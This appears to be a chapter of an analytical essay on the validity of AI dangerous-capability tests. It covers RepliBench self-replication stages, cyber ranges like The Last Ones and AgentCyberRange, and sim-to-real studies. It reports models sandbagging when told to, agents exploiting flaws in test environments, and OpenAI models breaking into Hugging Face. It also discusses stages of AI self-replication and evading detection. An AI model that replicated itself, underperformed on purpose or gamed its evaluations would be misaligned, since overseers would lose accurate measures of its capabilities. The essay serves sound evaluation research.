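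The argument in the template's own example probably no longer holds for the most capable models. According to UK AISI, no model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. The developer of such a model can hardly claim that it scores below an apprentice. This doesn't prove that the model can attack a power station, because the proxy task may be easier than the real attack. But without the inability argument, the developer has to show that safeguards would prevent the harm, which Goemans and colleagues call a control argument, or that the system would reliably refrain from causing it.

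### RepliBench and the parts of self-replication

The same reasoning applies to self-replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers. Testing this in full could release a system that nobody can shut down, so researchers have divided it into smaller tasks. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used 12 such tasks in 2023. One was to install an openly available model on a rented server, and another was to write a script that restarts an agent whenever its machine restarts.

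UK AISI published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, in 2025. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them, covering four stages: obtaining the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy running. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models exceeded 60%.

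UK AISI describes the self-replication tasks as simplified versions of the real actions and states that success on them doesn't guarantee success in a real setting. Failure is more informative, because a model that fails a simplified task would probably fail the real one too. In the third quarter of 2025, the strongest models were good at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves and keep the copies running. If the tasks were easier than the real actions, this was fairly good evidence that the models could not yet have replicated themselves on the internet.

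A hypothetical case shows how little an average over the parts reveals. Suppose a model succeeds at the four stages 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% of the time, which averages 60%. If the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 \approx 6.5\%.$$

Without assuming independence, the chance of completing all four stages could be anywhere from zero to 20%, the success rate at the weakest stage. If the model succeeded 95% of the time at every stage, its chance of completing all four would be at least 80%, since the failure rates would add up to only 20%. High scores on every part would therefore be alarming, provided that the parts cover everything the model has to do and it performs them as well in sequence as separately. Real self-replication also requires staying undetected throughout, which a test of separate parts doesn't measure.

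A low chance of success per attempt can still be dangerous if the model can try many times. A model with a 5% chance of replicating on each attempt would succeed at least once 92% of the time if it could make 50 independent attempts. If somebody noticed the first failure and shut the model down, it would get only one attempt, and its chance would stay at 5%. The number of attempts depends on the model's surroundings rather than on its skill at the tasks.

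An evaluator who doesn't want an agent to defraud a real bank has to build a mock one and decide which forged documents it will accept. In the real world, an agent could apply to many financial services and would need only one to accept it. The mock bank should therefore be as lax as the laxest service the agent could find. If it is stricter, the agent's failure doesn't show that it can't commit the fraud, and if it is laxer, the agent's success doesn't show that it can. A mock of an average bank would be accurate by ordinary standards, but it would support only the claim that the agent can get past average banks.

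Failing one part of a task shows that an agent can't complete the whole task only if it has no way around that part. For example, a person who wants a model to spread could pay for the computers, so the model wouldn't need to obtain money. METR's framework likewise doesn't require the model to steal its own weights or escape its developer's control.

RepliBench represents more of the outside world but splits the sequence into parts, and the alternative is to test the whole sequence in a smaller environment. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* takes this approach with systems that copy a local model in full, and a copy can survive on a local network without any outside connection. This tests whether a system can replicate from beginning to end, but it doesn't show whether the system could obtain a cloud account, because the copy doesn't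 need one.

RepliBench is most convincing as a comparison between models. Scores rose by more than 55 percentage points in about two years. The newer models are probably better at the real actions, because otherwise the tasks would have to overstate their ability by over 55 points more than they overstated the older model's, which is hard to believe. The scores provide no evidence of whether a model would try to replicate spontaneously, and UK AISI notes that even a perfect score would not show this.

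### The dispute over ecological validity

A common objection to sandboxes is that they sacrifice *ecological validity*, or how well findings from an artificial setting carry over to ordinary conditions. Zhu and colleagues accept that a sandbox may leave out parts of real use. They reply that the environment should match the purpose of the evaluation, and that researchers should describe it alongside any claim they make. A comparison of models needs matched conditions, whereas a study of robustness should vary the conditions deliberately. They regard controlled and live tests as complementary.

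In 1983, Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments against critics who dismissed them for not resembling real life. He argued that researchers often don't intend to generalise to real life. They may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can occur even if it rarely does. When they do generalise, the artificial setting may strengthen their conclusion. Mitchell (2012) counts appeals to theory like Mook's among the standard replies to doubts about external validity. Another is to run field studies, which show that the laboratory result also holds outside the laboratory.

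Some AI research closely fits Mook's description. UK AISI has confirmed that models told to do badly on a test can do so in ways that are hard to detect, though it had not caught any doing so unprompted. The instruction is artificial, but the result still shows that a low score need not mean low ability. An agent's failure also has the added force Mook mentions if the agent had a map and the source code and faced no alarms.

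However, his defence covers only part of what dangerous-capability evaluations are for. A government that asks whether a model could attack hospitals wants to know about real hospitals, so the evaluator does intend to generalise. A successful attack in the laboratory shows that one can occur in a hospital only if the laboratory was no easier to attack. Critics can therefore fairly ask how the test differs from a hospital, but they also need to ask whether those differences made the attack easier or harder.

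The philosopher Wendy Parker has developed the idea of matching into a general account of how to evaluate models, called the *adequacy-for-purpose* view. On this view, a model is good if it does the job somebody wants it to do, which depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on the model's resemblance to its target. A highly accurate model can be inadequate if its user can't interpret the results, and a method that corrects for a model's errors can make an inaccurate model adequate. If nobody can tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, Parker suggests looking for an easier purpose that is still of interest. UK AISI did something similar when it limited its claim about Mythos Preview to weakly defended systems.

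This is consistent with the five claims, but it doesn't replace fidelity. To find out whether a mock company's errors are all in the safe direction, the evaluator has to compare it with real companies feature by feature. The reply from Zhu and colleagues is incomplete for the same reason. They focus mainly on comparing agents, which can tolerate a large error if it affects all the agents equally, and they acknowledge that extending their argument to safety evaluations needs further study.

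In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard when the people who produce data are not the people who use them. The producers may not know the purpose. AI evaluations often have this problem. UK AISI might test a model to compare it with its predecessor, and a hospital might then read the result as an estimate of its own risk. An evaluator can't foresee every use, but she can report how her environment differs from real ones and whether each difference makes the agent's task easier or harder. The hospital could then see, for instance, that success in an undefended network does not show that the model could defeat the hospital's security team.

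## Studies that compared simpler and more realistic tests

Researchers can find out whether a more realistic test better predicts agents' behavior in the target setting by running the same agents in both the test and that setting. Much of the direct evidence comes from robotics, where failures such as dropping a can are harmless, whereas running real cyberattacks on hospitals for comparison would be a crime. Psychologists have made similar comparisons with people, and METR has some data on software tasks.

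### How to measure agreement with reality

Suppose that agent $i$ succeeds at a rate $x_i$ in the test and $y_i$ in reality. The usual measure of agreement across several agents is the *Pearson correlation*,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. It is 1 if the agents lie on a rising straight line when plotted, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. Psychologists use the same number to express a test's *predictive validity*, meaning how well scores predict later results.

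A high correlation can be misleading when the agents differ greatly in ability. Suppose three agents succeed 60%, 62% and 64% of the time in reality but 64%, 62% and 60% in the test. The test ranks them backwards, and the correlation is −1. If the evaluator adds a fourth agent that always fails in both settings, the correlation rises to 0.99, although she still can't use the test to identify the best of the three good agents.

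*Spearman's rank correlation* compares only the order of the agents, but it treats a trivial mix-up like a serious one. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore introduced the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each agent, one finds all the others that the test places on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real difference in success rate among them. The measure is the average of these differences over all $N$ agents:

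$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{j}\ |y_i-y_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(x_i<x_j)\neq(y_i<y_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the test gets the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose four agents have real success rates of 20%, 50%, 54% and 90%. A test that swaps the middle two has a rank violation of 0.02, and one that swaps the top two has a rank violation of 0.18. Spearman's correlation is 0.8 in both cases.

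None of these measures detects a test that is too hard or too easy for all models. If a test halves all four success rates, the Pearson correlation is still 1 and the rank violation is 0, but the scores are on average 27 points too low. A high correlation can therefore support the claim that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show that a model succeeds 30% of the time or that it is too weak to be dangerous. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates control programs for surgical robots, also reports the *mean bias error*, the average of $x_i - y_i$, which does show when scores are too low or too high overall.

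### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation agents in a real room and in a simulated copy. The room measured 6.5 by 10 metres and had cardboard boxes as obstacles. The researchers scanned the room in three arrangements. In each arrangement, a small wheeled robot drove between five points, three times per agent. Including the matching simulated runs, there were 810 runs in total. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

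One study first used nearly the same simulator settings as a 2019 public competition. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

The main cause identified in the study was an error in how the simulator handled collisions. When an agent drove into a wall, the simulator let it slide along the surface instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games do this because it makes movement smoother for human players. Over 500 million steps of practice, the agents had learned to use sliding as a shortcut around obstacles, but the real robot stopped whenever it bumped into something.

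Switching off sliding raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36. The room, boxes and images were no more detailed than before.

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine agents. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18, and from about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. Kadian and colleagues also used the same nine agents to choose the best of 22 combinations of settings, which probably makes the result somewhat too favourable. But they also had direct evidence of the problem, since they could see the agents sliding in the simulation. Later navigation research, such as *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of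 Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), also turned sliding off.

They also varied the random error in the robot's movements. Real robots never move exactly as instructed, and the researchers had a model of these errors based on measurements of the same kind of robot. Yet the simulation's predictions were most accurate with the errors switched off. Kadian and colleagues suggest that the error model may not have matched conditions in their room. If so, leaving out the movement errors was better than simulating them inaccurately.

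Some detail did matter, since the correlation fell by 23% when 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned surfaces were deleted. The paper doesn't explain why, but missing triangles may leave holes in the walls and boxes that the robot has to see and avoid.

### Matching colours and movements

Robots that handle objects are harder to simulate, because the outcome can depend on a slight difference in grip. Li and colleagues built a set of simulated environments called SIMPLER for two common robot arms and compared simulated and real results over about 1,500 runs. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, adjusted colours and textures, and tuned the simulated joints until the arm moved like the real one, but didn't try to copy the real rooms exactly. For six control programs, called policies, the average correlation between simulated and real results on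 one of the robots was 0.924.

The researchers then removed or altered the improvements to see which ones mattered. On a task of picking up a can, the rank violation was 0.031 with the tuned joints. It rose to 0.070 and then 0.100 as they made the simulated arm follow the real arm's movements less closely. Varying the can's mass and the gripper's friction changed success rates by up to 15%, but the simulation still ranked the policies well. The movement errors evidently affected the ranking more than these physical properties did, at least within the range they considered plausible.

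Making only part of a scene more realistic may have made one test worse. On a task of opening and closing drawers, the rank violation was 0.087 before any visual matching. It rose to 0.142 with the real background and a realistic drawer but an unadjusted robot arm, then fell to 0.050 when all three matched. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies between parts of the scene confused the policies. The experiment used only three policies, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

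Visual details that a human observer would probably overlook can also affect a policy's performance. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the adjusted versions. Li and colleagues predicted that the policy would also be sensitive to the real arm's appearance, and confirmed this by wrapping the arm in gift paper.

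### Newer policies and three simulators

SIMPLER predicted real-world performance less well for later policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares it with two other simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. The study used five recent policies, nine tabletop tasks, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. In each setting, the researchers changed the lighting or image quality, rearranged the objects, reworded the instructions or introduced unfamiliar objects. The figures below are averages over these changes.

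| Simulator | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | Rank violation | Most damaging change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 | Unfamiliar objects |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 | Rearranged objects |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 | Rearranged objects (it had no unfamiliar ones) |

Unfamiliar objects were also the most damaging change in the real world. The paper concludes that a good simulator should make policies fail as they do in the real world. This seems sensible, but three simulators are too few to establish it, and they differ in physics, graphics and much else.

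SIMPLER's decline from 0.924 to 0.402 may partly reflect different tasks and a different robot. The earlier set of policies also included one from the very start of training, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Still, *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that SIMPLER correlates poorly with reality for recent policies. A simulator that works well for one generation of agents therefore may not work for the next.

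The averages also don't show how much the results depend on the type of change being tested. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the instructions changed, but its rank correlation was zero when the lighting or image quality changed. With only five policies, a random order would have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time, so single results like these are weak evidence.

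In one of two further experiments that used only REALM, the researchers replaced a banana with five other objects, such as a carrot and a hot dog. The policies' success rates changed, but their ranking didn't. The researchers infer that the simulator's realism matters more than an exact match between objects. The experiment supports the claim that objects needn't match exactly, but it doesn't show which aspect of the simulator's realism kept the ranking the same, because the researchers didn't vary it.

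In the other experiment, the researchers trained the policies briefly on data from the simulator before testing them. This raised the average rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875 without any change to the environment. Some of the original error apparently came from the policies' unfamiliarity with simulated scenes rather than a lack of skill. Too much of this training could lower the correlation, because the policies might learn fixed movements.

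### Scanned rooms and learned simulators

By 2026, rankings from several simulators closely matched real-world rankings. Jain and colleagues turn a few minutes of video of a real scene into a simulation that combines realistic images with a conventional physics engine. The policies' scores in simulation had an average correlation of 0.9 with their real results, and of 0.98 with RoboArena, a large real-world benchmark.

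Another approach replaces the physics engine with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each movement. Jain and colleagues found that the openly available world models of 2025 predicted physical contact poorly. Seven months later, *RoboWorld* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.989 between results from its world model and from RoboArena for eight policies. The correlation was higher when the trials covered more varied scenes and tasks. An evaluator may therefore gain more from running an agent in many different environments than from perfecting one.

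*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, 2025) compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. The model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated how often they would succeed. It also correctly predicted which changes to a scene would harm one policy's performance most, with a correlation of 0.86. But the simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared out of nowhere while the robot was handling something else.

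Learned simulators can also overestimate real performance. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly higher. An evaluator would therefore have to measure each simulator's bias before using its scores as an upper or lower limit on real performance.

Other results are harder to interpret because the comparison with reality is small or missing:

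- *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its rankings against reality for one task and three policies. Two of the policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both.
- *H2RBench* (2026) had four methods per task, too few for stable rankings, so it pooled 16 combinations of method and task. Pooling gives more data, but the correlation may then partly reflect that some tasks are easier than others in both settings, which says nothing about the methods.
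- *BWM* (2026) compares six world models, whose correlations range from 0.483 to 0.986. These are correlations with another simulator, not with reality.

### Training is a different problem

A simulator can be good for training an agent but bad for predicting its performance. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained navigation agents for a four-legged robot in two simulations. The detailed one calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The simpler one ignored these forces and moved the robot directly to its next position once a second.

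In a real office lobby, agents trained in the simpler simulation reached their goal in all 15 runs. Agents trained in the detailed simulation succeeded 40% of the time with one simulator and about 67% with another. The simpler simulation ran so much faster that its agents got about ten times as much practice in less than half the time. The agents trained in the detailed simulation had also adapted to errors in its physics.

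Neither advantage helps an evaluator, who isn't trying to give an agent more practice. In Truong and colleagues' study, agents trained in one of the detailed simulators succeeded only 20% of the time in a simulated version of the lobby but about 67% of the time in the real one. An evaluator who relied on the simulated score would have greatly underestimated them.

The simpler approach worked partly because the robot's manufacturer had supplied a reliable program for moving the legs. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that training a robot to walk or handle objects skilfully requires detailed physics. They also improved the simple simulation by adding a model of the robot's movement errors, based on 6,000 measurements of the real robot. All the agents still reached their goals, and their route efficiency rose from about 83% to 88%. Kadian and colleagues had found no benefit from a similar addition,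 but they used it for testing rather than training and took their error model from earlier work.

Medical educators have found something similar with people. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, reviewed 24 studies that compared expensive, realistic simulators with simpler ones for teaching skills such as listening to the heart, surgery and resuscitation. Students learned from both, and the average advantage of the realistic simulators was only 1% to 2%. But these studies measured how much people learned, not whether their performance on a simulator predicted how they would treat patients. *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation based training* proposes that medical educators abandon the word "fidelity" and distinguish physical resemblance from functional correspondence.

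### Predicting how people will do a job

Personnel psychologists directly test how well selection methods predict job performance. In *The Validity and Incremental Validity of Knowledge Tests*, Lievens and Patterson (2011) compared two ways of selecting people for advanced medical positions. In a *situational judgment test*, candidates read about a difficult situation and judge possible responses. In an *assessment centre*, they act out such situations while assessors watch. The researchers tested whether the assessment centre, the more realistic method, predicted job performance better than the written test alone.

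According to *Can we get away with using lo-fi assessment to recruit advanced positions?* (2011), a blog summary of the research, the assessment centre explained only a few percentage points more of the variation in job performance than the written test did. The improvement mostly concerned qualities such as empathy. A written test can't show how a doctor speaks to a frightened patient, only what she thinks she should say.

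Lievens and Patterson also found that the written test fully mediated the effect of factual knowledge on job performance, which means that knowledge was related to performance only through the judgement that the test measured. A written scenario leaves out nearly everything about a hospital ward, but it can still require much of the judgement needed for the job.

The advantage of realism may be larger over a longer period. *Assessment centers vs situational judgment tests* reports that an assessment centre improved predictions of career success six years later, even after controlling for general mental ability and a video-based situational test. But an assessment centre usually also observes people for longer and in more situations than a situational test does, so the benefit may not come from realism alone.

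### Messy software tasks

There is much less evidence of this kind for software agents. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), two contractors and a researcher rated METR's test tasks for *messiness*, the number of features a task has that make real work harder than a tidy exercise, such as a situation that changes while the agent is working. Agents did worst on messy tasks that took people a long time, and best on short, tidy ones.

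This suggests that scores on tidy tasks overstate how well the agents of early 2025 would have done at real work. But the longer tasks also tended to be messier, and very few were both short and messy, so the effect of messiness is hard to separate from that of length. METR also notes that it chose the factors partly because they seemed likely to trouble models of the time. The relationship may therefore look stronger than it is, and corrections based on it may not work well for much later models.

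The ratings also don't show that messy tasks predict agents' success in real jobs better than tidy tasks do. To test this, METR would have to compare agents' scores on both kinds of task with their success in real jobs.

### Agents that look for flaws

In the robotics experiments, correcting an error that affected the outcome sometimes helped more than adding detail would have. The clearest example is sliding, where one change to the collision rule more than quadrupled the correlation. But Kadian and colleagues found that error because they had a real room for comparison.

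People are less likely to expose such errors. A person steering the simulated robot might have found the sliding convenient without thinking further about it. Candidates in an assessment centre may flatter the assessors, but they rarely try to get the job by exploiting flaws in the simulation, such as an actor playing a patient who accepts any diagnosis. Crude tests can work well for people partly because people play along with them, so the finding that realism adds little to tests of people may not apply to AI agents.

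Unlike the navigation agents, language-model agents don't usually practise in the test environment for millions of steps, but they can look for shortcuts during a single run, as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did. One agent that finds a flaw can sharply lower the correlation between a simulator's results and real ones. Suppose that five agents succeed 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time both in a test and in reality, which gives a correlation of 1. A sixth discovers that the mock company's login page accepts an empty password, and it succeeds every time in the test but only 10% of the time in reality. The correlation falls to about −0.06, even though the environment hasn't changed and nobody could have detected the flaw from the first five results.

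An evaluator of cyberattacks usually can't discover this by testing agents in a real company. But eight of the nine navigation agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, and she could look for the same warning sign. When an agent does surprisingly well, she can read the logs and check whether each step that led to its success would have worked on a real network. This won't reveal flaws that made the test too hard, because an agent stopped by such a flaw leaves no successful attack to examine.

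## Cyber ranges, from hidden flags to the open internet

Evaluators can't check a cyberattack test against real companies, so they have mostly tried to make the test more like a real company, one improvement at a time. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, which has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023, began by questioning models in chats, then gave agents capture-the-flag tasks, and then built cyber ranges.

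### Four gaps in capture-the-flag tasks

In February 2025, Ghanem explained why UK AISI was moving from capture-the-flag tasks to ranges. Nearly all the tasks ran on Linux in flat networks, and they rarely contained red herrings or good defensive monitoring.

| What the tasks lacked | What this did to the environment |
|---|---|
| Windows and other operating systems | Narrowed its scope |
| Barriers between parts of the network | Made it inaccurate, since machines could reach others that a real firewall would have hidden |
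| Red herrings | Removed detail that would have slowed the agent's search |
| Monitoring | Narrowed its scope, and gave false responses to anything a security team would have stopped |

The flat network is the most obvious of the four errors. The machines are present but the connections between them are wrong, so a quick scan shows the agent nearly everything it could attack. In a company network with firewalls, the agent would have to take over one machine to find out what lies behind it.

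Ghanem's team mostly built new environments from scratch, though each gap could be fixed separately, for example by adding a monitor or a few irrelevant machines to an existing task. They ran complete virtual machines on their own servers, which let them arrange the network as they liked and install ordinary software with its security flaws left in. They had considered using containers with firewall-like barriers between them, but containers would still have made it hard to run anything other than Linux or to monitor the network realistically.

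The parts of a range also have to fit together. Ghanem gives the example of a suspicious-looking PDF on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network. Programs that generate ranges by combining attack routes from a list tend to leave out such connections. They can produce a large network in which every machine is plausible but no document refers to any other machine, so an agent gains no advantage from reading the documents carefully.

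Companies already sold ranges for training people, but Ghanem found that these often gave the player few things to try because they were built to demonstrate a particular weakness. He says better ones are scarce because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, which he thinks is probably a good thing.

UK AISI's ranges deliberately started with the agent already inside the network, because there are many ways to get in and the institute wanted to know what would happen next. The simulated companies also had no employees for the agent to deceive.

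### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

UK AISI tested models on two ranges in the spring of 2026. *The Last Ones* simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. *Cooling Tower* simulates an industrial control system.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

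The increase from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, a difference at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence, because the earlier version had not come close to finishing it.

Since three of the April attempts finished all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18. They would have averaged only about 12 if every step had been equally hard, so the hardest steps seem to come fairly late in the attack, unless the agents were running out of budget by then. An evaluator with time to check only a few steps against real networks should start with the hardest ones, because they decide whether an attempt succeeds.

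The ranges were also harder to solve completely than UK AISI's self-contained tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. But two ranges are a very small sample of networks, and the institute does not use them to estimate the trend in the length of tasks models can complete.

UK AISI describes the ranges as sequential attack chains. They are more detailed than the earlier tasks, have more accurate connections, and cover much more of an attack, but they are still undefended.

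### Why a stalled attack said little about industrial systems

When Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower in April, it had not yet reached the industrial stage, as The Decoder reported. Let $p_1$ be the model's chance of getting through the office part, and $p_2$ its chance of completing the industrial part once it arrives. Its chance of completing the range is

$$p = p_1 \times p_2.$$

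If $p_1$ is close to zero, $p$ will be too, whatever the value of $p_2$. The result would have been the same whether the model was hopeless at attacking industrial machinery or extremely good at it.

Even the successes in May leave $p_2$ uncertain. The newer version's success rate on the industrial part was somewhere between 30%, if it got through the office part in all ten attempts, and 100%, if it got through only three times. The logs would record how many attempts got through the office part, which would narrow this range.

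An evaluator who wants to measure $p_2$ separately can start the agent inside the industrial part. This narrows the scope of the test without making the remaining part less accurate. The difficulty is deciding what to give the agent at the start. An agent that had got through the office network would have passwords and some knowledge of how the company works. If the evaluator provides neither, the industrial part becomes harder than it would be in a complete attack.

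The failure did support a different claim, that this version of the model was unlikely to carry out the complete attack with that budget and set-up. In April, that could have somewhat reassured a power company whose office network resembled the one in Cooling Tower, but not from May onwards. It would have been much less reassuring if the company's industrial systems were directly reachable from the internet, because an attacker could then skip the part where the model got stuck.

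### Decoys and defences

UK AISI said in both April and May that it intended to add active defences to its ranges. Some of these features appear in AgentCyberRange, a publicly released set of environments (Liu, Dai et al., 2026). One part tests attacks on web applications, and the other tests *post-exploitation*, which is what an attacker does after getting a first foothold.

The post-exploitation part has eight ranges with 156 machines in total, of which 43 are on the intended attack paths and 113 are decoys. Each range has three to seven subnetworks, and the agent can cross between them only through particular machines. When the agent takes over a machine, it leaves a file there, and a checking program looks for the file.

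Liu and colleagues tested six agents, allowing each up to 500 steps and two hours per range. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had the highest average success rate, 31.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 was second with 15.0%, excluding 12 attempts in which it refused to continue. An agent's results could vary widely between attempts. GPT-5.5's score rises to 43.9% if a task counts as solved when any of three attempts succeeded.

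The decoys affected the results because agents wasted many steps on machines that led nowhere. Leaving out a machine that nobody can break into can therefore change the outcome of an evaluation. Suppose an attack takes 300 steps and the range has 14 decoys, which is about the average. An agent that spends 10 steps on each decoy finishes in 440 steps. One that spends 20 on each would need 580 and runs out of budget, though it would have finished without the decoys.

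Adding machines that are not immediately useful to an attacker makes the network more detailed, but more accurate only if the proportion of useful machines is roughly realistic. Liu and colleagues are surely right that most machines in a real internal network are not immediately useful. In a company with 2,000 machines, though, the useful ones could be much rarer than 43 in 156, or a single shared password could make hundreds of machines useful. The appropriate proportion depends on the kind of company the evaluator has in mind.

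Some ranges also have anti-virus software that removes suspicious files, and honeypots, which are fake services meant to attract and expose intruders. Some machines restart periodically, so an agent can lose access it has gained. In some ranges, another AI agent acts as a defender and responds to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. Liu and colleagues list evading defences among the skills needed in four of the eight ranges.

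The agents could often adapt when anti-virus software removed their files, but they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that real defenders might have noticed them. However, the agents may have been able to act more quietly. The researchers told them to "iterate aggressively" and said that reaching many machines usually counted for more than gaining full control of one. These instructions partly explain the noise, and a real attacker would probably give different ones.

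Evaluators also can't easily tell from the published scores how well the defences work. The ranges with defences differ from the others in layout, software and attack paths, so the defences may not be the cause of a lower score. To isolate their effect, evaluators would need to run the same agents in the same range with and without the defences.

AgentCyberRange also omits phishing, attacks through software suppliers, and attacks on Windows domains, which many companies use to manage their accounts and computers. Its networks consist of containers, which Ghanem's team had rejected partly because the team wanted to include Windows. AgentCyberRange therefore improves on The Last Ones by including defenders, but it lacks machines that UK AISI considered essential.

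### Hints and coarser actions

Liu and colleagues also varied how much the agents knew about the ranges without changing the ranges. At the lowest level, the agent received only the addresses where it could start. The next level added a map of the network, and the highest added details of particular weaknesses.

| Average success rate | No hints | Map | Map and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
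| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |

The map made almost no difference to GPT-5.5, but the details of the weaknesses helped it considerably. Its main difficulty seems to have been finding out which machines were vulnerable and how, rather than finding its way around. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse with the map, either by chance or because the extra information lowered its score.

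An evaluator claiming that an agent can't complete an attack should look at the column with all the hints, because a real attacker might have inside information. With those hints, GPT-5.5 solved 68.3% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, more than twice its average without them. For a claim about attackers who know nothing about the company, the first column is more relevant. The networks are equally accurate in all three cases, but they represent different target settings.

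The agent's available actions can also be more or less detailed. Incalmo, a penetration testing system that Singer, Lucas and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets a model give broad orders, such as to spread to another machine, and leaves the individual commands to other software. Models using Incalmo got further in networks of several machines than models that had to write the commands themselves.

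A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an attack takes ten broad orders, each order requires five commands, and a model writes each command correctly 95% of the time. Even if it always knows what to do next, its chance of getting all 50 commands right at the first attempt is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 7.7\%.$$

If reliable software writes the commands, the model succeeds every time. Real agents can correct many of their mistakes, so the software would usually make less difference. But the low score without the software would show that the model struggles to write commands, not that it can't plan an attack. An attacker could build the same software, so an evaluator who wants to claim that the model can't carry out an attack should provide it.

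Such help doesn't solve every problem. In one range, the agents broke into a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for passwords, so they missed the rest of the attack. Liu and colleagues gave the same unsolved cases to PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing, and it failed for similar reasons. The mistake was in deciding where to look, and better tools for carrying out decisions would not have corrected it.

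### Real products with no planted flaws

A range can contain real software and still have an artificial way in, because its builders chose the weaknesses. AgentCyberRange's web applications have 110 known weaknesses, 36 of which the researchers inserted. The agents also found genuine weaknesses that weren't among the 110, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI. The researchers left these out of the score because they had to check them by hand.

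Irregular's *FrontierCyber* goes further and makes such discoveries the purpose of the test. Its targets are real phones, databases, browsers and other products in a lab, usually with their normal protections. Irregular, the security company that also built CyScenarioBench, doesn't plant any weaknesses or tell the model where to look. For each challenge, it sets the system, the goal (such as reading a protected file) and the model's starting position, including its tools and budget. The model still succeeds by retrieving a hidden flag, a value that becomes visible only when it reaches the goal.

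This is probably as accurate as a test of one product can be, because the target is a real phone with no features left out. A success on an up-to-date product in its usual configuration shows directly that the product is vulnerable, so there is no need to establish that a mock version resembles it. However, most of the challenges described so far are narrow. They test whether a model can break into a phone or database, but not whether it could move through a company's network. Irregular still lists tests with richer networks or alarms as future plans.

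Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the same version of the test. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

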